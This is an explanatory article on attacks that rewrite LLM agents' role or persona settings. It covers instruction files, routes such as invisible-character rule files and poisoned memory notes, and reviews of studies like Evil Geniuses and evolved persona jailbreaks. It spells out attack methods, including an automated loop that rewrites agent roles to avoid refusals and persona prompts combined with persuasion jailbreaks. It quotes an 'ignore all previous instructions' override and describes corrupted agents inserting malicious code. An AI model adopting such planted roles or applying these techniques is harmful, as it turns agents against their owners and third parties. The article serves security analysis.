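# Attacks that change an LLM agent's role or persona settings to make it cause harm

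## Role settings in LLM agents and who can change them

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools, such as a command shell, a file system or an email account, over several steps to finish a task. The model has no built-in information about the job a particular company or person wants done, so the software around it supplies that information in ordinary prose at the start of each session. The role setting is the standing part of that prose, which describes the agent's identity, character, duties and rules, wherever the software stores them. The persona is the part of the role setting that covers character, values and manner of speaking.

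A role setting can be very short. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, keeps its persona in a text file named SOUL.md, and the sample file in Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md* opens by describing "a pragmatic senior engineer with strong taste". The owner can change the persona without retraining the model, either by editing the file or by typing one command that overlays another persona, such as a pirate or a patient teacher, for the session. This convenience also makes role-setting attacks possible, in which an attacker changes an agent's role setting so that the agent behaves harmfully afterwards.

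### One coding agent from start-up to action

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents what enters the model's context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and in what order. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a user asks the agent to fix a login bug. The table covers that session until the agent starts to answer. The token counts are illustrative (a token is a word or part of one).

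| Text, in order of arrival | Who normally writes it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anthropic, as maker of the tool | 4,200 |
| Memory notes | The agent, in earlier sessions | 680 |
| Facts about the machine; lists of tools and skills | The software and authors of add-ons | 850 |
| The user's personal CLAUDE.md file | The user | 320 |
| The project's CLAUDE.md file | The project's team | 1,800 |
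| The request | The user | 45 |
| Source files, search results and rules for particular folders | Anyone who can write to the project | 8,170 |

The model has already received nearly 7,900 tokens before the request arrives, and the user's terminal has shown none of them. The agent then reads the relevant code, explains the bug, edits two files and runs the tests.

The table omits the model provider's rules because they act mainly through training. Anthropic trains its models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them. An attacker who edits text files can only add instructions that conflict with this training, not remove its effects from the model.

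The next setting is the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation. Providers train models to treat it as more authoritative than ordinary input. The deployer writes it. For Claude Code, the deployer is again Anthropic, but a shop or bank that builds a product on another company's model writes its own system prompt.

CLAUDE.md is an instruction file, a text file that an agent loads as standing guidance. Products put these files in different places, so the same sentence can have the standing of a system prompt in one product and of a user's message in another. Anthropic delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks for files named AGENTS.md, first in the user's global folder and then from the top of the project down to the working folder. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex joins these files,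 up to 32 KiB by default, and the files nearest the working folder override the others because they come last. Hermes also uses SOUL.md, an identity file, which is an instruction file that states who a personal agent is and whom it serves. Hermes scans SOUL.md for known injection patterns, then puts it at the front of the system prompt and places AGENTS.md further down.

### Why the role setting outweighs later text

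OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them. System-level rules, which only OpenAI can issue, rank next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines that context can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some.

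In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets the model up as a maths tutor that gives hints and withholds solutions. A student orders it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should offer another hint, because the developer outranks the student. Recency matters only between instructions of the same rank. OpenAI places developers above users partly for commercial reasons. It wants to give developers broad latitude, and it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out in the market.

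This is how the models are intended to behave. Providers train their models to follow this ordering, usually called the instruction hierarchy, but OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

Where the ranking holds, it protects the role setting from hostile users and web pages, but if an attacker has changed the setting, it also keeps honest users from overriding it. The application labels each message with its source, so when an attacker's sentence arrives under the developer's label, the model has no direct way to detect that someone else wrote it. The root rules still outrank that sentence, but they mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the ranking itself. They should therefore block an openly criminal instruction, but they might not block one that looks like an odd rule set by the developer.

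Instruction files control the model less reliably than system prompts do, at least in Claude Code. Anthropic calls them "context, not enforced configuration", does not guarantee strict compliance, and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between two files that conflict. But Claude Code loads the files in every session, and when a conversation fills the context window, it replaces the conversation with a summary and rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation can disappear at that point.

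A file's authority also depends on how it is loaded. A document that an agent opens while working is a tool result, which has no authority on OpenAI's scale. But Claude Code loads the same document as a user message if someone has saved it under the right name in the right folder.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and success rates

A jailbreak is a prompt, usually from the user, that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks give the model a role. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that maintains the public ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists "persona switching" as a common strategy, in which the user tells the model to adopt an identity that permits unrestricted answers. These jailbreaks put the role in the request itself, whereas a role-setting attack changes the standing text that defines the agent's role.

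In prompt injection, an agent obeys instructions hidden in material it reads while working, such as a web page. MITRE uses the term more broadly to include malicious prompts that a user types in directly.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's criterion for success, and it means little unless the reader knows that criterion and the set-up. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make a commercial web agent give credit card details to a fake shop. The agent gave up the details in all 10 trials when a Reddit post sent it to the shop, but the attack failed in all 10 trials when the researchers gave the agent the shop's address directly. Studies of harmful requests often report a refusal rate instead, which is the share of those requests that a model declines to answer.

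### Routes to the role setting

The simplest way to change an agent's role settings is for an insider to edit them. Anthropic lets an organisation's IT staff install a single CLAUDE.md that applies to every user, and a project's CLAUDE.md reaches the whole team through source control, the shared store of the project's code. Anyone allowed to edit either file can change the agents of every colleague who receives it, without breaking into anything.

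Outsiders can change an agent's role settings through its software. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) describes attackers who exploit a flaw in the application, or in a third-party library that manages its conversation history, or who intercept the traffic between the developer and the model. An attacker can also publish a software package with a back door or a ready-made app whose system prompt is already poisoned. Guo and Cai assume this access in their threat model, so their list of possible routes is little evidence of how often attackers use them.

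People also download personas and coding rules that strangers have written. Reading the file first is a weak safeguard because an attacker can write instructions into a rule file in invisible characters, as the company Pillar Security showed in March 2025. PromptRiskDB's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* summarises this demonstration.

A planted file needs no installation. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md from the folder where the user starts it and from every folder above, and it loads copies in subfolders when it opens a file there. In June 2026 it did not read AGENTS.md, but by November it did so in projects without a CLAUDE.md, which gives attackers a second file name to use. In interactive sessions, Claude Code shows a line on the screen saying that it has loaded the file. If a project's instruction file would import text from outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the user first. Anthropic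 says this is to protect users from files that other people commit to a shared project. Nous Research's agent, Hermes, is stricter about its identity file, SOUL.md, which it loads only from the agent's home folder, so a copy planted in a project has no effect. Nous Research says it chose this for predictability, and Hermes still loads the project's AGENTS.md.

Finally, an attacker can persuade the agent to do the editing. Claude Code will add a line to CLAUDE.md if the user asks. It also writes memory notes on its own initiative, and the first 200 lines or 25 KB of these load at the start of every later conversation. A prompt injection on a hostile web page could therefore become a lasting part of the role setting. According to Anthropic, an edit to CLAUDE.md in the middle of a session usually takes effect in the next one, when the web page is no longer in view. Researchers have tried this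 attack on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own devices, and OpenClaw's threat model lists tampering with the agent's configuration as one way an attacker could maintain access.

MITRE's ATLAS covers the result of most of these routes under *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081), which describes changes to an agent's configuration files that outlast a single agent and affect every agent sharing them. The entry is broader than role settings, covering the system prompt, knowledge sources, tool settings and security controls such as the requirement that a human approve risky actions. MITRE created it in September 2025 and, in its July 2026 data, grades the technique "Demonstrated" and prompt injection "Realized". All three case studies that PromptRiskDB attaches to the technique are researchers' exercises. Persuading an agent to write instructions into its own memory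 falls under a related entry, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. A role change can therefore appear in ATLAS as a jailbreak, as context poisoning or as a configuration change, depending on where the text ends up.

### Whose agent, and whose intent

In all the routes above, the attacker is trying to change an agent that belongs to someone else. The owner and users are therefore among the likely victims, and much of the defence is ordinary computer security, which means controlling who can edit the file and making sure someone would notice a change.

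An attacker can also configure his own agent. He writes the system prompt himself, so he does not need to gain access to it, and file permissions do not stop him. The provider can hinder him through the model's training and any monitoring it does. The victims are third parties, such as people who receive the agent's phishing emails. Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction between malicious users, who deal with the agent directly, and external attackers, who manipulate the material it depends on.

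Harm can also occur without an attacker, when a deployer writes a persona carelessly and the agent behaves in ways the deployer did not foresee. Testing before release might prevent this, but access controls would not, because the deployer is authorised to edit the persona.

The same system prompt could come from a criminal's own set-up, a hijacked customer-service agent or a tactless marketing department, and the model may be unable to tell which. OpenAI notes that its models, when running inside another company's application, cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. Experiments in which researchers write a malicious system prompt themselves therefore show how the model responds to such a prompt, but not that an attacker could have put it there.

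### Two kinds of harm

A changed role setting can make an agent comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, or respond harmfully to an innocent one. Guo and Cai give the example of a user who asks for a dental clinic and receives a phishing link. They distinguish this from a less noticeable attack that only degrades the agent's work, such as an added line that lowers every score when the model rates the mood of sentences.

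Their formal definition covers both. If *f*(*s*, *x*) is the model's response to a user's prompt *x* under the system prompt *s*, then replacing *s* with *s′* counts as system prompt poisoning when *f*(*s′*, *x*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *x*) for at least one *x*. The definition requires only that the responses differ, so a deployer who tells the agent to answer in French satisfies it. Any experiment therefore has to add its own test of harm.

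Harm from harmful requests and harm from innocent ones require different tests. Researchers can test harmful requests by counting refusals before and after the role settings change. Innocent requests usually produce no refusals, so somebody has to inspect the output. The two kinds of harm also tend to occur in different situations. A person who configures his own agent for crime will mostly make harmful requests, while the users of a hijacked agent are mostly honest. They may ask for a login page and get one that works but has a security hole.

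## Evil Geniuses: rewriting the roles in a simulated software company

ChatDev is an open-source program that simulates a software company. A user asks for an application, and agents with job titles such as chief executive, product officer, technology officer, programmer and reviewer design, write, test and document it in a fixed order. Each agent is an LLM that follows a role setting for its job and a company description that all the agents share. Anyone who installs the program can edit these texts. This feature was added on 30 July 2023, a month after the first version, according to the release notes of ChatDev (2023).

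In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) rewrote these texts and then sent the company harmful requests. Their study began the research on role-setting attacks on agents. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 by default and on GPT-4 in one comparison. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the attack would work now. The differences between roles are of more lasting interest.

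The experiment tests whether the agents comply with harmful requests, not whether they harm honest users. It best fits an attacker who installs the simulated company and configures it for his own use. An insider could also alter the agents' prompts. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to LLM agents, describes a member of ChatDev's development team who plants instructions in one agent's system prompt that take effect only when a user's request contains a trigger.

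### How the loop rewrites a role

Tian and colleagues first rewrote ChatDev's company description by hand so that its staff would answer any request, however dangerous. They borrowed from DAN, a well-known jailbreak persona. Writing such texts by hand is slow and covers only the strategies the writer thinks of, so they then automated the work.

Evil Geniuses defines the task as finding a transformation *G* that turns an agent's original system prompt *p* into a harmful version, *p′* = *G*(*p*). An agent running on *p′* should produce messages *m* that a detector *D* classes as harmful (*D*(*m*) = 1) rather than innocuous (*D*(*m*) = 0). The new prompt must also keep the meaning of the original role, and *G* must work automatically on many different roles.

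Evil Geniuses rewrites a role through a conversation between three LLM roles: a prompt writer, a suitability reviewer and a toxicity tester. The writer drafts a new version of the original role that keeps the job but places it in a sinister role-play. The reviewer judges whether the draft works as a role, answering only true or false. The tester installs the draft as the target's system prompt and asks the target a harmful question. If the reviewer rejects the draft or the target refuses the question, the writer receives the result and tries again. The loop ends when a draft passes both checks or the loop reaches a preset limit. Tian and colleagues scored an attack as a failure if it had not succeeded within five steps.

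The suitability check exists because ChatDev's agents depend on one another. A programmer needs a design, and a reviewer needs code. If a product officer with a rewritten role acts so villainously that it never delivers a design, the project stalls and produces no harmful program. Someone attacking a single chatbot does not have this problem because he wants only one answer.

The loop can rewrite the company description that all the agents share, in a system-level attack, or the role of a particular agent, in an agent-level attack. The agent-level attack changes the agent's personality but keeps its core functions.

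### Refusals and actual harm

Tian and colleagues started their set of harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used list. Many of its entries repeat one another, so they filtered it and added new questions, along with two extra categories (AI rebellion and attacks on machine-learning models). The final set has 72 questions in 12 categories, with five to ten in each.

Evil Geniuses reports three attack success rates. The most lenient counts every response that does not explicitly refuse. The second counts responses that contain some details of the harmful behaviour, and the strictest counts only those with complete details. The table gives all three for ChatDev running on GPT-3.5.

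| Text that the attacker rewrites | No refusal | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company description (system-level) | 98.61% | 51.38% | 40.28% |
| Agents' roles (agent-level) | 93.06% | 36.11% | 27.78% |
| Product officer only | 80.56% | 34.72% | 20.83% |
| Chief executive only | 75.00% | 29.17% | 16.67% |
| Technology officer only | 68.06% | 26.39% | 18.06% |
| Programmer only | 6.94% | 4.17% | 1.39% |
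| Reviewer only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only 72 questions, each one changes a result by about 1.4 percentage points. After the system-level attack, the company refused only one question but gave complete harmful details for just 29. If the partly harmful responses include the fully harmful ones, as the definitions suggest, then 34 of the 71 responses that were not refusals contained no harmful detail. The first measure counts an attack as a success even if the company starts a project on a dangerous theme and produces something useless.

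The design of the loop probably widens this gap. The toxicity tester checks only whether the target refuses, so the writer gets no feedback on whether the answer would help anyone do harm. The no-refusal rate therefore mainly shows that the loop succeeded at avoiding refusals. The fully harmful rate is a better measure of danger, though it depends on a judgement about when the details are complete.

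None of the tables gives results for an unaltered ChatDev, so we can't tell how much of this harm it would have produced anyway. The last row is the closest to a control. Only the reviewer's role was changed, and ChatDev refused all 72 questions. An almost unaltered ChatDev therefore seems to refuse such requests, so the rewritten roles probably caused most of the compliance in the upper rows.

### What the agents produced

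ChatDev responds to requests by building software, so when Tian and colleagues asked it how to make a bomb, it returned a program on the subject. The test set also included requests for manuals, false news stories, malicious code and discriminatory programs, and the agents could produce code, documents and pictures. Tian and colleagues show several programs that they call extremely threatening and say ran without repair. These are selected examples, and the researchers don't report how many programs worked or assess how much the programs would help a criminal.

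Agents sometimes made harmful output harder to catch by breaking a task into smaller pieces that looked harmless separately, then combining them over several rounds. The form of the output also made it harder to catch. GPT-4's content filter accounted for most of the responses the model discarded, but programs and documents made by ChatDev on GPT-4 often got past it. Tian and colleagues proposed filters on the role settings themselves, among other defences.

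### Which role the attacker changes

ChatDev refused fewer than a fifth of the questions when only the product officer's role was rewritten, but 67 of 72 when only the programmer's was. Attacks on the design phase also worked better than attacks on the coding phase, with a no-refusal rate of 90.28% compared with 73.61%, and a fully harmful rate of 34.72% compared with 23.61%. Attacks on the testing and documentation phases never succeeded.

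Tian and colleagues attribute this to the agents' rank and the order in which they work. Senior agents instruct junior ones, so a corrupted officer can pass a harmful plan down to them. Tian and colleagues also report cases in which other agents gradually took on the attacked agent's values. ChatDev works in sequence, so if the designers refuse a request, the project ends before the reviewer has anything to review. The zero for the reviewer is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer is hard to corrupt, since a rewritten reviewer may never get the chance to do harm.

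Later work with honest users supports this reading. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) paired each of 40 ordinary software requests with each of 12 malicious behaviours, such as recording keystrokes or encrypting the user's files. They added the malicious task to the profiles of agents in the design, coding or testing phase, and ran the 480 cases on GPT-4o-mini. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the finished software contained malicious behaviour that would run. In a separate check, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human ones about 86% of the time.

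On ChatDev, the ranking of agents by attack success was the reverse of the one in Evil Geniuses. Changing the testing agents alone gave the highest success rate, 71%, while changing the design agents almost never worked. A likely reason is that the request was innocent, so there was no refusal for a corrupted designer to prevent. The designer's hidden instruction also has to survive every later stage, whereas the testing agents are the last to change the code. The studies used different models and different rewrites, which may also have contributed to the reversal.

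Wang and colleagues also found that changing every agent was never the most effective attack. On ChatDev, corrupting the coding and testing agents together worked less well than corrupting the testing agents alone. The researchers suggest that the testing agents reconsidered when they received malicious code from the coding phase.

In a third experiment, the chief executive was the most effective role to corrupt. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built a small simulated software company in which every other agent talks only to the chief executive. They gave one agent at a time a hidden goal, told it to keep doing its normal job, and left out the easy cases in which that agent could carry out the harmful action itself. A corrupted chief executive got the programmer to do what the attacker wanted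 in 83% of attempts. The reviewer and the tester succeeded in 28%, the designer in 22%, and the agent that handles files in 6%.

One published transcript shows how a corrupted junior role can still succeed. The user had asked for a simple game. The corrupted reviewer praised the code and kept recommending an extra error-tracking library. The chief executive passed the suggestion on as ordinary feedback, and the programmer added the library.

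These results make sense if an attack's success depends on the power of the roles it changes. If the request is harmful, the attacker needs the agents that decide whether to accept it, but if the request is innocent, he needs an agent that others obey or one that makes the last change to the product. The same job title can carry different powers in different frameworks, so the title alone is not enough to identify the best target. Wang and colleagues found that the coding agents were the most effective single target on MetaGPT, another simulated company, and on AgentVerse, which recruits agents to suit each task.

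### Comparison with single models

Tian and colleagues conclude that LLM agents are less resistant to attack than single models. They base this on the handwritten attack, which they adapted to three frameworks and also tried on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. CAMEL, the third framework, pairs an agent that plays the user with one that plays an assistant.

| Target of the handwritten attack | No refusal, AdvBench | No refusal, 72 questions | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
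|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 95.19% | 88.89% | 41.67% | 15.28% |
| GPT-4 alone | 56.15% | 61.11% | 30.55% | 20.83% |
| CAMEL (GPT-3.5) | 96.92% | 94.44% | 34.72% | 29.17% |
| MetaGPT (GPT-3.5) | 97.31% | 98.61% | 47.22% | 31.94% |
| ChatDev (GPT-3.5) | 100.00% | 98.61% | 51.38% | 40.28% |
| ChatDev (GPT-4) | 81.92% | 87.50% | 43.06% | 38.89% |

Tian and colleagues write that the frameworks scored higher than the models alone on both the fully harmful and partly harmful measures. The fully harmful rate, the strictest measure, supports this. GPT-3.5 gave fully harmful answers to 15.28% of the questions by itself and to between 29.17% and 40.28% inside a framework. For GPT-4, the rate rose from 20.83% alone to 38.89% in ChatDev. The partly harmful rates are less consistent, since CAMEL's is lower than that of GPT-3.5 alone.

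It is harder to say why. Tian and colleagues point to the number of agents, arguing that more agents mean more roles that an attack might compromise, more rounds of conversation in which to attack, and a chain reaction once one agent is compromised. But the frameworks also differ from one another and from a bare model in their prompts, workflow and the kind of product they make. A framework built to turn a vague request into a finished program will tend to give fuller answers to harmful and harmless requests alike. Isolating the effect of the number of agents would require adding agents to one framework while keeping everything else fixed.

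Later studies suggest that structure matters more than the number of agents. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems and measured how far the quality of the work fell on a scale from 0 to 100. The average drop was 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, where a senior agent compares the work of several others, 10.5 where agents talk as equals, and 23.7 where each agent passes its work down a line. Group size does not explain this ranking, since the hierarchical systems had three or four agents and the systems of equals had between two and five.

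An attack's success may also depend on which agents receive the user's message. In one test, Wang and colleagues left the agents' roles unchanged and put the malicious instructions in the user's request. This attack succeeded in 93% of cases on ChatDev, which sends the request to all its agents, and in 45% on MetaGPT, which sends it only to the first. With corrupted agents and an honest user, MetaGPT did worse than ChatDev, and the best attack succeeded in 84% of cases. Adding a safety warning to the honest user's request cut success by 45% on ChatDev but by only 7% on MetaGPT, perhaps because MetaGPT's later agents never received the warning.

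Tian and colleagues also conclude from the GPT-4 row that more capable models may do more harm once they stop refusing. In ChatDev, 28 of GPT-4's 63 non-refusals were fully harmful, compared with 29 of 71 for GPT-3.5, a difference too small to support the claim. The single-model results support it better, with 15 of 44 for GPT-4 and 11 of 64 for GPT-3.5.

### What the automated loop adds

Tian and colleagues removed parts of the loop to see what each contributed to agent-level attacks, counting any response without a refusal as a success. On ChatDev, the writer alone succeeded for 40.28% of the questions. Adding the suitability reviewer raised this to 47.22%, while adding the toxicity tester instead raised it to 76.39%. The full loop reached 93.06%. On GPT-4 alone, the corresponding figures were 37.50%, 44.44%, 61.11% and 68.06%.

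Most of the gain thus came from trying a draft on a target and revising it after a refusal. The results also give some support to the idea that a role must fit its job. With the tester in place, adding the suitability reviewer made the attack succeed on 12 more questions on ChatDev but only five more on GPT-4, which has no workflow to disrupt. Without the tester, the reviewer added five questions in both settings, so the evidence that it helps more in the simulated company comes from only a few cases.

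The results for GPT-3.5 are less usable. Tian and colleagues write that the agent-level attack reached 97.50% on AdvBench, but their ablation table reports the same figure for their own set of 72 questions. That set cannot produce 97.50%, because 70 successes make 97.22% and 71 make 98.61%. The figure matches 507 of the 520 requests in AdvBench's standard list. The table's 52.88% for the writer alone on GPT-3.5 is also impossible with 72 questions. The column therefore seems to mix two datasets, and a reader cannot safely compare its 97.50% with ChatDev's 93.06%.

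The loop's advantage over the handwritten attack is also doubtful. Tian and colleagues call their agent-level attack superior, and on AdvBench it beat the handwritten text on GPT-3.5 by 97.50% to 95.19%, a gain of 12 requests in 520. However, the loop could revise its text for each request, while the handwritten text stayed the same. On ChatDev, the handwritten company description did better than the agent-level loop on all three measures. The system-level loop's three scores match the handwritten description's to two decimal places. This could be a coincidence or a row copied by mistake, but either way the tables contain no evidence that automation made the system-level attack more effective. Automation clearly saves labour for an attacker who wants to rewrite many roles.

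The system-level attack stayed ahead of the agent-level attack on ChatDev, but it lost its lead against a single model. When Tian and colleagues gave the loop's prompts to one model, the system-level prompts started ahead on AdvBench, with a no-refusal rate of 45.96% against 39.62% for the agent-level prompts. After repeated revision, the agent-level prompts led with 97.50% against 88.65%. The system-level attack may do better on ChatDev because it reaches every agent at once, which is no advantage when there is only one model.

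### Tests on newer models

ChatDev has changed since 2023. Its developers now call the simulated company a legacy version, and the current product is a general platform where users assemble groups of agents without writing code. Researchers have since tested altered roles on several later models.

Huang and colleagues similarly automated the rewriting of roles. Their program analyses an agent's assigned tasks, lists ways of doing them slightly wrong, and writes a new profile that keeps the original functions but introduces errors that are hard to notice. Average performance fell by 11.42 when the agents ran on GPT-3.5 and by 18.22 on GPT-4o. The GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of their hidden task during long conversations, especially when other agents asked them to correct mistakes. GPT-4o followed the corrupted role more faithfully. In this study, the altered roles did more damage with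 the more capable model, but the damage was faulty work, and malicious code was not tested.

Nöther and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. They counted an attack as successful if the targeted harmful action occurred, which they checked mainly by searching messages and tool calls for set keywords. In their simulated software company, 81% of the attacker's goals on GPT-4.1 and 30% on Qwen3 were achieved by at least one corrupted role. Averaged over all the roles, the success rates were 28% and 12%. An attacker who can choose the right role therefore succeeds much more often than one who has to use whichever role he can reach. Models that produced better work tended to be easier to exploit, but attacks succeeded least often overall on Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering.

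Wang and colleagues tested the widest range of models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, where the attack succeeded in 88% of cases, o3 (81%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (72%). In that part of the study, the agents' roles were intact and the malicious instructions came from the user, so the figures do not measure a role-setting attack. None of the three studies tested a model newer than 2025, and none repeated the original experiment, in which a rewritten role has to overcome a model's refusal of an openly harmful request.

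## Evolved persona prompts: fewer refusals, but little more harm alone

Research on single models had already linked personas to harm. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5's system prompt to assign it 90 personas, from dictators to "a good person", and asked it mostly for negative remarks about countries, religions and other groups. The paper measured how often the model responded to requests for toxic remarks and how toxic its responses were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a persona, the model responded 13% of the time, with an average toxicity of 0.11. As "a bad person", it responded 96% of the time and toxicity rose to 0.62. As "a normal person", it responded 38% of the time, but toxicity rose only to 0.14.

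Later that year, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, matched each persona to a type of harm, such as an aggressive propagandist for disinformation. GPT-4 invented the personas and wrote the text that made a target model adopt them. Across 43 categories, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% on the open model Vicuna-33B, and from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2. GPT-4 also judged the answers and missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates were probably higher. The low starting rates don't show that the models were refusing, because a model could answer some of the questions harmlessly, such as "How might someone spread their perspective widely?"

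All these models are now obsolete, and the most harmful personas were openly unpleasant characters. Later work looked for personas with no visible connection to harm.

### A search that rewards fewer refusals

In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted a single persona that would lower refusals for any request. They used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters candidates and keeps the best ones. They started with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films, from which GPT-4o removed the names, appearance and backstory. Hermione Granger, for example, became a confident, diligent person with a passion for learning.

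In each round, an LLM merged five random pairs of personas (crossover) and rewrote, expanded or shortened five more (mutation). The researchers put each of the ten new personas in the target model's system prompt, sent the model 200 jailbreak prompts from the TrustLLM benchmark, and used a classifier to count refusals. They then kept the 35 personas with the lowest refusal rates out of the 45. Forty rounds required about 80,000 responses and took four and a half hours. The search was slower without either crossover or mutation, and starting with varied personas helped more than starting with ones that already had low refusal rates.

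Zhang and colleagues ran the search separately on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Before the search, the most effective of the 35 original characters cut GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on AdvBench to 47.5%. On GPT-4o, the most effective one only cut it to 93.7%. These figures are for personas in the system prompt. With the personas at the beginning of the user's message, the lowest refusal rate on GPT-4o-mini was 62.7%, and with them at the end it was 84.8%. On GPT-4o, the position made little difference.

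### What replaced the refusals

The researchers tested the winning personas on 520 AdvBench requests that they had not used in the search. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response contained any harmful content. When GPT-4o-mini was also the target, the persona cut its refusals from 513 (98.7%) to seven (1.3%), but harmful answers only rose from 25 (4.8%) to 26 (5.0%). With the persona, at least 487 responses were neither refusals nor harmful.

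In one of the paper's examples, a model with a playful persona responded to a request to teach identity theft with some jokes and advice on protecting one's identity. When asked for a bomb tutorial, it proposed a fizzing craft volcano. Most people would call these responses refusals, but the classifier did not count them because they lacked the usual refusal phrases. The search had rewarded any persona that made the model avoid those phrases, even if the model still declined in a more cheerful tone.

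The persona was more useful to attackers who also disguised the request. Zhang and colleagues combined it with PAP, a jailbreak in which an LLM rewrites a harmful request with a persuasive justification, such as research into public safety. On GPT-4o-mini, PAP alone produced harmful answers to 48.1% of the AdvBench requests, and adding the persona raised this to 68.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona makes the model less likely to refuse, so a second attack is more likely to work. The rise in harmful answers fits this suggestion and would be hard to explain if the persona only changed the wording of refusals.

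Adding the persona led to more harmful answers but did not make the average answer much more severe. GPT-4o-mini also scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the average score for PAP barely changed with the persona, going from 3.10 to 3.13. On GPT-4o it fell from 3.30 to 3.14, although the share of harmful answers rose from 54.6% to 71.2%. One possible reason is that the evolved personas often ask for short sentences, which leave little room for detailed instructions. The persona also made some attacks less effective. On GPT-4o, a jailbreak template called GPTFuzzer produced harmful answers to 43.1% of the TrustLLM prompts by itself and 40.7% with the persona.

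An attacker can combine the persona with PAP only if he controls both the system prompt and the user's request. Someone who configures his own agent controls both. Someone who has tampered with another person's agent may control only the persona, and honest users don't write persuasive jailbreaks. In that case, a persona like this one would mainly change the agent's tone.

### Refusal rates and harm rates

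Many jailbreak studies would have scored the persona alone as an almost complete success. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method as searching each response for set refusal phrases and, if none appears, assuming that the model complied and counting the attack as successful. Zhang and colleagues detected refusals with a classifier instead of a list of phrases, but counting every response it didn't label a refusal as a success would have given an attack success rate of 98.7%, compared with 5.0% when the judge looked for harmful content. The Evil Geniuses results had a similar but smaller gap.

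Refusal counts can also make a model look safer than it is. The GPTFuzzer template asks for a well-behaved answer followed by a badly behaved one. On TrustLLM, the classifier marked 92.8% of GPT-4o-mini's responses to this template as refusals, while the judge marked 47.9% as harmful. These figures add up to 140.7%, so at least 40.7% of the responses were marked as both.

Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the harm judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 49 of the 50 "harmful" ones and 46 of the 50 "not harmful" ones. The judge can therefore miss more harm than the 0.2-point difference between the harm rates of 4.8% and 5.0%. If it misses more in chatty answers than in flat refusals, which seems likely, the persona's real effect was somewhat larger than one request in 520, but still far smaller than the change in refusals.

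The result also depends on what the search selects for. In a further experiment on GPT-4o-mini, Zhang and colleagues kept the personas that produced the most harmful answers rather than those that produced the fewest refusals. The table compares the best personas from each search on 1,200 TrustLLM prompts that neither search had used.

| Persona in the system prompt | Refused | Harmful | Harmful when combined with PAP |
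|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 22.5% | 44.1% |
| Selected for fewest refusals | 3.4% | 28.8% | 53.3% |
| Selected for most harm | 23.7% | 45.1% | 43.7% |

With the persona selected for harm, the model refused seven times as often as with the other persona, yet it gave many more harmful answers. A persona can therefore cause considerable harm without PAP, although the prompts here were already jailbreaks, so the persona was not the only attack in use. The persona selected for harm gave no advantage when combined with PAP. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had become too specialised to help another attack.

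### Transfer to other models

Zhang and colleagues tried the GPT-4o-mini persona on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the GPT-4o persona on DeepSeek-V3, without further searching. Each cell of the table gives the AdvBench figure without the persona, then with it.

| Target model | Refused | Harmful | Harmful with PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2% → 1.5% | 3.7% → 4.8% | 54.6% → 71.0% |
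| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% → 24.6% | 0.2% → 9.6% | 59.8% → 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% → 87.5% | 4.6% → 5.6% | 49.3% → 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7% → 62.7% | 1.9% → 3.3% | 48.9% → 63.6% |

On GPT-4o, the persona evolved on another model worked almost as well as the one evolved on GPT-4o itself. Llama still refused 87.5% of the requests with the persona alone, but when the persona was combined with PAP, Llama's harmful answers rose by 31 points, the most of any model. The persona's effect on plain requests was therefore a poor guide to how much it would help another attack.

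### The characters that evolved

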